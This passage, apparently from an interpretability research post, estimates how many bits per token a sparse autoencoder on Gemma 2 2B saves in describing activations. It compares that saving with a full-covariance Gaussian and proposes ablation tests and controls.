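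A rough calculation for Gemma, like the earlier one for GPT-2, shows why the result is not obvious. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active, and it explains 85 per cent of the variance in 2,304 dimensions. Identifying the active latents takes about 1,640 bits per token, and sending their values at Ayonrinde and colleagues' precision of 7 bits takes another 1,120. Encoding the remaining 15 per cent of the variance takes about 3,150 fewer bits than encoding the whole activation with a Gaussian that has the same variance in every direction. The net saving is therefore about 390 bits per token.

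A full covariance matrix could save as much without any sparse features. If half of the principal components had four times the variance of the other half, modeling that difference would save about 370 bits. The variances of real activations are often more unequal than that. The sparse model could also exploit unequal variances, so its remainder should have its own full covariance matrix.

The most informative test would combine a sparse dictionary, a dense component and variation in vector norm in one model, then remove them one at a time. If removing the dictionary made the description of new vectors much longer, the other two could not substitute for it. The test vectors should come from new documents, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as unseen. Gaussian vectors with the same covariance would serve as a control, since the dictionary should not shorten their description.

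Researchers could also fit the sparse model once with a Laplace prior and once with a prior that makes most coefficients exactly zero, to see which version describes new vectors better.
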